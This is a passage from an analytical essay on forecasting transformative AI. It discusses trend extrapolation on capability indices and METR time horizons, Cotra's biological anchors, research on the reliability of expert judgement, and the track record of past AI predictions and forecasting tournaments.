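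The projection was 1.4 points too low, which is about five weeks of progress. Some of that error may be noise in the index. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results can move an old score by about a point. A forecast of no further progress would have missed by 12 points.

The projection depended heavily, though, on which years set the slope. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, which makes the earlier rate roughly 8 points a year. Projecting from December 2025 at that rate gives about 160. If the index had existed in March 2023, a forecaster who extended the older trend from GPT-4 would have expected about 153 by September 2026, which is 14 points too low, or nearly a year behind at the newer rate. To do better, she would have needed evidence other than past scores that growth would accelerate.

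Extrapolating a straight line worked very well for nine months, but this is only one test, and the forecaster already had more than a year of data from the faster period.

### METR's time horizons

Points on an index mean little to anyone who doesn't use it. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress in working time instead. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long each takes a skilled person. It then has an AI system attempt them. The system will usually succeed at tasks that take people a minute and fail at those that take them weeks, and METR fits a curve to the results in between:

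probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the probability is 50%. The fitted value of h is the system's time horizon.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. The model would fail half of all five-hour jobs, so it couldn't be trusted with them. If b were 0.69, an illustrative value, the model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 80 minutes.

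METR plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope gives a doubling time, which depends on where the data begin. The table extends METR's three lines from a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

| Data since | Doubling time | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
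| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,610 hours |

After two years, the slowest line reaches less than two working weeks and the fastest about nine months of full-time work, though all three lines are fitted to the same measurements. A forecaster who wants a single number has to judge whether the faster progress since 2024 will last, because the fitted lines don't show this. Later estimates of the doubling time cluster around four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), for example, gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% time horizon. With a four-month doubling time, a time horizon of 320 minutes would grow to about 43 hours in a year.

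METR also corrected the measurements in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Taking 20% off the starting value delays every later milestone by about a third of a doubling time, which is four weeks on the fastest line and nine on the slowest. The correction would also flatten the slopes a little, since it affected recent models most. It still matters much less than the choice of starting year.

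Early results in 2026 were above all three lines. Extended by ten weeks, to February, the lines give horizons of 7 to 9 hours, but METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March but could establish only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because its task collection has too few long tasks. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but described them as not robust.

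All three projections for November 2026 are above 16 hours, so METR can't use its current tasks to tell which is right. Panels of forecasters who predict time horizons have the same problem. The trend may well be continuing as before, but the current tasks are too short to measure it. METR could add longer ones, but it would need to know how long they take people, and timing a skilled person on a month-long task is expensive.

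### What level counts as transformative

Even a forecaster who extrapolates a trend exactly right needs to know what level it must reach to produce the change she is trying to predict. Karnofsky compares this problem on Cold Takes to heating water. Someone who has never seen water boil might see no sign of bubbles in a still pan. But if she knows that water boils at 212°F and that the temperature has risen from 70°F to 150°F, she can forecast bubbles anyway. He thinks AI may be similar, in that a few measurable trends could lead to a sudden and unfamiliar change. However, nobody knows how far those trends would have to go before AI changed in this way.

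Karnofsky would like to plot the "impressiveness" of AI systems over time and extend the line, but he knows no way to measure impressiveness that experts would not fiercely dispute. He describes one friend in AI research calling a new result huge while another calls it minor. AI also need not pass through stages that people recognise. If systems matched insects, then mice, then monkeys, they might not equal a ten-year-old child until shortly before they could do science. He also raised the possibility that AI would master tasks that take a person one second, then ten seconds, and so on, which is quite close to what METR later measured. He expected that even this progression could be confusing to forecast from.

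The METR lines show how much the threshold matters. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink their assumptions once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks. The table compares a lenient version of that threshold, 80 hours of work, with a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Data since | Horizon reaches 80 hours | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | January 2028 | Mid-2030 |
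| 2023 | April 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2024 | November 2026 | December 2027 |

Reaching either threshold wouldn't necessarily make AI transformative. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work, and a system could do a year's worth of that work while being unable to run a hospital or a laboratory. A system well below either threshold might also transform the economy if companies found enough uses for it. Forecasters therefore have to judge what level of capability would be transformative before they can use the trend lines to estimate a date.

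Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt to estimate the threshold at which AI becomes transformative, in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, then projected when someone could afford that much by extrapolating trends in the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the size of AI budgets. She based her estimate of the training requirement on people, the only known example of general intelligence.

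Cotra started with an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, by which time the brain has done about 10²⁴ operations. If training an AI system is like raising a child, it would take roughly that much computation. But the brain is also a product of evolution, so Cotra used the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations, as an upper anchor. Her other anchors fell between the two. For most of them, she assumed a neural network that used about as much computation as a brain and estimated how much data it would need to learn from.

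The top and bottom anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If the computation that developers can afford grew tenfold every two years, they could afford the bottom anchor 34 years before the top one. Refining the price trend cannot close a gap that large. Cotra handled it by weighting the anchors, with 5% on the childhood anchor, 10% on evolution, and most of the rest on neural networks.

In its review of AI forecasts, Epoch gives the resulting median as 2052 and classes Cotra's report as a model-based forecast, separate from forecasts based on judgement. But as one reader pointed out, Cotra used her own judgement to set the weights, and these had a large effect on the answer.

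In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. One reason was that she now had a lower and more specific bar in mind, which was AI that could greatly speed up AI research itself. She had also come to think that cheaper kinds of training might be enough. Both reasons concerned how much computing would be needed, so a forecaster would not have found them by tracking the price of computing from 2020 to 2022, even perfectly.

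GPT-4 has since provided a partial test of the childhood anchor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, some twenty times the amount in a human upbringing, and it did not transform society. This is evidence against the most optimistic reading of the anchors, which Cotra had never thought likely, but not against the others.

Better definitions would remove some of the disagreement about thresholds, but probably not all of it. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Still, the inputs they list as carrying "genuine predictive signal" are all quantitative: trends in computing, investment, and the regular improvement of AI systems with scale. Premise 2 therefore holds for transformative AI, which has no data series of its own, but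 not for many of the developments that lead up to it.

### Adjusting a trend by hand

A forecaster can extrapolate a trend and then adjust the result using her own judgement. Businesses routinely do this, so there is good evidence on how well it works.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of the forecasts their software produced, and a food manufacturer adjusted 91%. The adjustments took a great deal of managers' time, but at three of the companies they reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points.

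Large adjustments tended to improve the forecast. Fildes and Goodwin argue that managers usually overrule the software by a wide margin only when they have reliable information about a coming event that the statistical forecast does not include, such as a sales promotion, because senior colleagues will notice if they are wrong. Small adjustments made little difference and sometimes made the forecast worse. Managers often seemed to make them to show that they were doing their job.

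The direction of the adjustments also mattered. More than a third of upward adjustments at these three companies should have been downward. For example, the software forecasts sales of 600 units, the manager raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the improvement would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing.

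The fourth company, a retailer, seemed to do much worse. Its upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, even though everyone called the result a sales forecast. AI forecasts can have the same problem when forecasters use "transformative AI" to mean different events.

Many of the bad adjustments were reactions to noise. Sales go up and down at random, but people easily find a reason for each movement afterwards. Fildes and Goodwin repeat an example from Taleb. On the day in December 2003 when American forces announced the capture of Saddam Hussein, the price of US government bonds rose, and Bloomberg News gave the capture as the reason. Half an hour later the price fell, and Bloomberg gave the same reason.

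The forecasters also paid too much attention to recent data. At one company they never used sales figures more than three years old, because "back then the trends were different", but there was no sign that they had checked this. Sometimes they fitted their statistical methods to only six months of data.

An AI forecaster who uses METR's doubling time since 2024 also discards most of the record. She may be right to, since the faster recent rate did better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but she should have a reason beyond the last few points looking steep. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was above every trend line, but it is a weak reason to raise a forecast, because one model's result on a limited set of long tasks could just as well be noise. A new export ban on AI chips, or a law that halted large training runs, would be a better reason to adjust because, like a sales promotion, it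 would be a known event that the past data did not reflect.

The comparison with sales has limits, because sales managers find out within weeks whether an adjustment helped and have made thousands of others, while nobody has that experience with transformative AI. Even with plenty of feedback, experts can make forecasts worse. Mullins cites a 1983 study by Robert Carbone and colleagues in which accuracy fell when experts reviewed and modified quantitative forecasts.

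In Gruetzemacher's procedure, an expert sees an extended trend and judges whether it is reasonable, which is a form of judgmental adjustment. The evidence from the four companies suggests asking the expert not only to correct the trend line but also to name the event that will bend it, when she expects that event, and how much it will change the forecast. The organiser should write the answers down so that someone can check them later. In a separate survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

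## What makes an expert's forecast worth trusting

Gruetzemacher's third premise is that judgement can supply what statistics cannot. Knowing a subject well and forecasting it are different skills, though people who accept the premise often assume that an expert can do both. A heart surgeon who has done several hundred operations can probably say which patients will recover quickly. But she has no special knowledge of robotics, hospital budgets or the law, which she would need to forecast what share of heart operations robots will perform in 2045. She has also never made a forecast like this and found out whether it was right.

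### When experts judge well

In 1994 Fergus Bolger and George Wright reviewed studies of expert judgement and, according to Goodwin and Wright, found good performance in only six and poor performance in nine. They explained the difference by two features of the task, ecological validity and learnability. Ecological validity is how closely the question resembles the expert's normal work, including the units used for the answer. Learnability is how much a person can improve at the task, which requires either objective data and models or regular, usable feedback. Bolger and Wright argued that experts perform well when both are high and poorly otherwise. Without a way to learn, an expert may do no better than a novice. They developed this explanation after seeing the results of only fifteen studies, so those studies are not an independent test of it.

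The US National Weather Service's official forecasts are subjective probabilities, and for some kinds of weather they were more accurate than the statistical techniques available at the time. The forecasters see the output of those techniques before making their own forecasts. They also state probabilities routinely and soon find out whether it rained.

Life underwriters, who judge how risky it is to insure someone's life, lack good feedback. If an underwriter accepts a bad risk, the customer may not die until 20 years into a 25-year policy. Firms instead assess trainees by how closely their judgements match those of senior colleagues, so underwriters can pass on their opinions for decades without learning whether those opinions are correct. When Wright and colleagues gave experienced underwriters a task as close to their real work as an experiment allowed, the underwriters did little better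 than lay people.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes skilled intuition as recognition, in which the expert notices a cue and remembers what it meant before. Skilled intuition therefore requires an environment with reliable cues and enough practice and feedback for the expert to learn them. The two psychologists reached similar views on expertise even though they had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders.

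Some environments offer too few cues for practice to help. If public information could predict a share's price, traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved. In others, the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the infection and made his own predictions come true.

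Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein think most professionals are skilled at only some of their tasks, a pattern they call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well, yet have no skill at judging whether its shares are too cheap. The analyst's confidence is a poor guide to which judgements she is good at. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers. Results from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure about each new candidate.

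Job titles are also a poor guide to expertise. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among insurance analysts, which is hard to reconcile with the result for life underwriters.

### Clinical against statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes included students' grades and patients' risk of violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

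Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, repeated the comparison with 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein counted 63 of these studies in which formulas were more accurate, 8 in which clinicians were, and 65 that showed no difference.

One reason a formula can outperform an expert is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from the results of a personality test. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, then gave the clinician and the formula new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It contained no medical knowledge beyond the clinician's own, but unlike the clinician, it always gave the same answer for the same facts.

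These results apply only where there are data, so they don't refute Gruetzemacher. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl compare two ways of combining "a data set about an individual or group". Kahneman and Klein add that building a formula requires a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. Forecasters of transformative AI have none of these. Researchers also can't score either method until they know the outcomes, so no study of this kind could have included transformative AI.

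The meta-analysis therefore can't show how experts perform when no formula is available. It still gives a reason for caution, because an expert who is inconsistent when a formula exists will probably be just as inconsistent without one.

### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, ran a study much closer to the problem of forecasting AI. Over almost 20 years he collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins, a typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, and the three ratings were supposed to add up to 10.

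Later accounts of Tetlock's study differ on how many forecasts he collected. Goodwin and Wright write that he collected 82,361 and that the experts "performed worse than chance". *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000 predictions, and Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives some 28,000. The numbers are probably compatible, since 82,361 probabilities, at three per question, would cover about 27,500 questions.

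Verdicts on experts' accuracy are hard to reconcile. According to Cato Unbound, the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Only one group of experts did worse than chance. Tetlock's own description is also milder than Goodwin and Wright's. In *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, he and Gardner call chance a baseline "that some people can't beat".

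The groups differed mainly in thinking style. Tetlock called experts hedgehogs if they applied one big idea to everything, and foxes if they drew on many smaller ideas and changed their minds more readily. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

He also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the comparison with chance was unfair to the experts. The questions were hard, and having a list of answers to choose from helped the random guesser. Without that list, someone guessing next year's growth rate at random might say 60%, which no economist would.

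Kahneman and Klein note that Tetlock's experts forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. They blame the environment and call the task "simply impossible". That may be too strong, because Collins reports that sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin, so at least some of the outcomes must have been predictable. Accuracy seems to depend heavily on how far ahead experts forecast. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that it is very hard for anyone to do much better than chance on questions five years ahead, and that those who manage it do no better than simple extrapolation.

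In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that experts know less than they think on some kinds of question. He does not conclude that they are useless. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he says that people who cited his book as a reason to ignore experts on the consequences of Brexit were misreading it in a "somewhat dangerous" way.

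### Availability, anchoring and base rates

Goodwin and Wright argue that experts who can't learn from feedback have to rely on heuristics, or mental shortcuts. These often work, but Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that they also cause predictable errors.

People who use the availability heuristic judge an event to be likely if examples come easily to mind. After a week of reading headlines about a hacker who used a chatbot, a forecaster may think AI-assisted attacks on power grids are more likely, even though one widely reported case is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Conversely, she may treat the chance of an AI system causing a war as zero because she can't recall one ever doing so.

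Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting it too little. Kahneman and Klein describe asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group the same question about $30,000. When both groups then estimate the average price, their answers should differ by about $35,000.

An AI forecaster might anchor on the present. Asked for the longest time horizon of any AI system two years after Claude Opus 4.5, she might start from that model's 320 minutes, double it twice to allow for fast progress, and answer 21 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would double six times in two years and reach 341 hours. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues list this flattening of long-term trends among the known weaknesses of human forecasters. Her lower figure could still prove right,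 but she should be able to explain what will slow the trend.

People anchor on the probability of a single step when they judge a whole chain of events. If an AI scenario needs ten independent developments and each has a 90% chance, the whole scenario has only about a 35% chance.

People neglect base rates when the vivid details of one case lead them to ignore how often something usually happens. Goodwin and Wright cite a survey in which more than 80% of entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70% or higher, while the survival rate for new businesses was as low as 33%. The founder of an AI company might likewise give her team an 80% chance of building human-level AI within ten years because of its talent and new method. She should first ask how often ambitious research programmes succeed that quickly. Davidson's tentative estimate of a 1 in 300 chance in the first year would give her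 about 3% over the ten years. She may have good reasons to go higher, but she would need a lot of evidence to reach 80%.

### The conditions applied to AI

A machine-learning researcher's expertise is likely to be fractionated too, meaning that she judges some questions in her field well and others poorly. The table applies Bolger and Wright's conditions to four questions that someone might ask her.

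| Question | Does it resemble her work? | When does she learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this change make our model train faster? | Yes | Within days |
| What will the best score on this benchmark be in six months? | Partly | In six months |
| What share of office work will AI do in ten years? | Hardly | In ten years |
| When will transformative AI arrive? | Hardly | When it arrives, if it does |

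An expert could become good at forecasting AI benchmarks. If she forecast 50 a year and checked the results, she would soon learn whether she tended to guess too high or too low. But if she made one ten-year forecast a year over a 40-year career, she would wait ten years for her first result and see only about 30 in all. By then, her early lessons would be about technology that was long out of date.

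An expert who forecasts when transformative AI will arrive would get no feedback until the forecast had stopped being useful. Until then, she can compare her date only with other people's. Her skill at the everyday questions in her field could also make her too sure of that date. Kahneman thinks that professionals become overconfident about the long term partly because they get plenty of encouraging feedback on short-term tasks.

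Even when experts get feedback, they can explain it away. The experts Tetlock studied said things like "I was almost right" and "my timing was just off". Such excuses would be especially easy to make about AI, since people disagree about what would count as human-level or transformative.

Superforecasters have a tested record, but AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the questions in their 2011–2015 tournament generally looked less than a year ahead. Tetlock estimated that superforecasters' forecasts 400 days ahead were about as accurate as ordinary participants' forecasts 80 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but it shows little about forecasts for the 2040s.

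### Checking a forecast of 1%

Some of the most important questions about AI concern unlikely disasters. Suppose a government asks two experts how likely AI is to cause a certain kind of disaster this year, and one says 1% while the other says 0.1%. If the disaster would cost £100 billion, the expected loss is £1 billion by the first estimate and £100 million by the second, so the government would like to know which expert has the better forecasting record.

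Imagine that both experts have given these same answers to many independent questions, and that the true probability was 1% every time. When an event doesn't happen, the expert who said 0.1% has the better Brier score by 0.000099. When it does happen, the expert who said 1% is better by 0.017901. Her average advantage per question is therefore

0.01 × 0.017901 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081

Her advantage on any single question varies far more than this, with a standard deviation of about 0.00179. Over n questions, the standard error of her average advantage is 0.00179/√n. A common requirement is that a difference be at least two standard errors:

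0.000081 = 2 × 0.00179/√n

This makes √n about 44, so the government would need **about 2,000 questions** to tell the two experts apart.

Tetlock's experts answered only about 100 questions each on average, too few to reliably distinguish a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and then an expert who said 0.1% for each gets a better score than one who correctly said 1%. Other statistical tests could detect the error with fewer questions than scoring requires, but they would still need several hundred. The questions also have to be independent, but many AI disasters would share causes.

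According to AI Impacts, the organisers of the tournament that produced the superforecasters chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. So even if a superforecaster is excellent at distinguishing 30% from 40%, we can't learn from her tournament record whether she can distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often check forecasts of disaster only after a disaster has happened. Suppose a valley floods in 5 years out of 100. One forecaster gives a 5% chance of a flood every year, and an alarmist gives 95% every year. These are their Brier scores, where lower is better:

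| Years scored | Says 5% every year | Says 95% every year |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 years | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Only the 5 flood years | 0.90 | 0.0025 |

Anyone who looks only at the floods will miss the 95 false alarms and think the alarmist is almost perfect. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and showed that it also affects forecasts of quantities. They simulated 10,000 partly predictable outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew everything that anyone could know in advance. An "extremist" took her forecasts and added 2.5 to each. Over all the cases, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35.

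Real forecasters have faced this kind of selective judgement. After the 2008 financial crisis, the media celebrated economists who had predicted it. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after they failed to warn the public of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. The scientists were not finally acquitted until 2015.

If people check forecasts only after disasters, an honest forecaster will look bad even if she is well calibrated. Similarly, if a shop's manager reviews only the days when strawberries sold out by noon, the demand forecasts for those days will nearly always look too low. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who expects to be checked this way has a reason to exaggerate the risk.

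Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. In the flood example, this means collecting all the years in which the alarmist gave a 95% chance of a flood and finding that floods came in only 5% of them. If AI causes a catastrophe, reporters will look for the people who predicted it, and some will have predicted one every year. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a forecaster because nothing has happened yet. If she correctly puts the chance at 1% a year, there is still an 82% chance of 20 years without a catastrophe.

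### Knowledge that no data set contains

Defenders of expert forecasting can reply that, apart from any track record, an expert may deserve trust for knowing about a cause that the data don't record. Onkal-Atay, Thomson and Pollock, in *Judgmental Forecasting*, call such information a "broken-leg cue", a term that goes back to Meehl. A formula might correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will make a better forecast for this week. An AI researcher may similarly know about the failure of a laboratory's new method months before it shows up in any trend.

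Some evidence supports this reply. Onkal-Atay and colleagues report that people forecast more accurately when they know the background to the numbers, though only a few studies had tested this properly. In some comparisons, judgement also beat statistical models, especially when people had few data points and were forecasting further ahead. AI forecasting resembles those conditions more than it resembles Meehl's studies, but the researchers could still check the forecasts against outcomes.

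Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and uncovered a range of warning signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses had learned these signs by caring for many sick babies and seeing what happened to them. No AI researcher has had a comparable chance to learn the signs of transformative AI.

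A well-tested theory can sometimes replace that experience. An engineer can say whether a bridge longer than any yet built will stand, because other people have tested her theory of loads and materials on thousands of smaller structures. AI models improve predictably with more computing power and data, which gives researchers a similar but less reliable basis for forecasts. But nobody has a tested theory of how those improvements would transform an economy. An expert's causal knowledge therefore deserves more weight in forecasts of what the next models can do than in forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. An expert who relies on a theory to forecast that date should also say what the theory predicts for next year, so that others can check it.

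## How accurate forecasts of AI have been

People have been forecasting AI since the 1950s, and some of their forecasts can now be checked because the predicted dates have passed. Checking them tests Gruetzemacher's third premise, that judgement can supply what statistics cannot. If experts need feedback to become good forecasters, they should be better at forecasting next year's benchmark scores than the arrival of human-level AI.

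### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied predictions about AI made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for machines with human-level abilities.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. When someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and when someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. Vaguer predictions required judgement. For example, if someone wrote in 1970 that AI would arrive within thirty years, Armstrong could read this as a range from 1970 to 2000, which gives 1985, or as a deadline, which gives 2000.

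Predicted dates for the arrival of AI were commonly 50 years apart, so at least one date in each such pair must be wrong by 25 years or more. Many predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and these showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures.

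The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had one for how the person reached the prediction, and 62 entries in it were marked "expert authority", the same number as the supposed experts. That label apparently covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, so an AI researcher who explained her reasoning would have been counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could spot the error because the data were public.

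Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were extremely sparse. Still, the groups' forecasts no longer look alike, although nobody can say yet which is closest to correct. People who work on AGI may expect it soon because they know more, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it soon.

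Good judgement could also lead forecasters to keep placing AI about twenty years away. If AI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the correct median forecast would stay 20 years away until AI arrived. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same data, shows that predictions made before and after 2000 had similar waiting times. This similarity fits a constant yearly chance as well as it fits bias.

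The 15 failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. In 2012, the only errors anyone could observe were predictions that were too early, because a prediction that is too late cannot fail until AI arrives. Most of the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 survey did not predict AI too early, since they thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. But the database counted the whole survey as a single prediction.

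People who compile public statements may also record claims that AI will arrive before some date but overlook claims that it will arrive after one. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the combined effect of such biases at less than a decade and recommends giving surveys somewhat more weight than public statements.

To explain why these dates are hard to get right, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which is progress that comes from work and money, from insight. Managers can estimate when a team will finish a video game, even though it involves a lot of creative work, because people have made many games before. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem, because they can't say when anyone will have the necessary idea. Many AI predictions assumed that human-level AI would follow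 once computers matched some measure of the brain, such as its operations per second. This assumption treats the whole problem as grind, and the predictors often gave no argument for why new ideas wouldn't be needed.

In a follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They found experts generally overconfident and thought models superior to expert judgement. However, five famous predictions can't show how common overconfidence is among experts.

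### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A fairer test requires many people to answer the same precise questions before anyone knows the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast the risk of global disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and answered dozens of related shorter-term questions.

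The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. A similar post by Rose Hadshar reverses the numbers, but her own tables show that 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk, so Williams's version must be right. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then grouped superforecasters with each other and experts with each other, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Later they merged the groups so that the two sides could argue, and participants then submitted new forecasts. Participants could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive written reasons. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, far longer than a survey takes.

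The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. These concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters did about as well as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

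Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. In a ranking of 100 participants, a typical member of the public would have come about 97th. Some of that gap is probably due to effort, since the public only filled in a survey. But the result suggests that careful judgement is much more accurate than casual judgement, whether it comes from a specialist or a practised generalist.

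### Four surprises about AI

The two groups differed more on AI. Three of the questions were about AI systems' future scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level there in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

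| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts were further from the actual results on every question listed. The superforecasters gave AI a 1 in 43 chance of winning an olympiad gold by 2025. The experts thought it about four times as likely, but still very unlikely.

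Four misses in the same direction may amount to less than four separate pieces of evidence. If each benchmark percentage is the chance a group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, all three benchmark results fell within the top 20.1% of the superforecasters' expected range. A calibrated forecaster would see a result that high about one time in five. The chance of seeing three would be 0.8% (0.201³) if the results were independent, but could be as high as 20% if one underlying cause moved all three together.

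The real figure must lie between the two. General improvements in language models raise scores on mathematics, exam questions and reading together, so anyone who underestimated those improvements would have been wrong on all three. The same calculation for the experts, with 43.5% as the limit, gives 8% to 44%, which is consistent with bad luck on benchmarks alone.

The experts' advantage could come from knowing more about AI. It could also come from a general tendency to expect fast progress, and the climate questions give some reason to suspect this:

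| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
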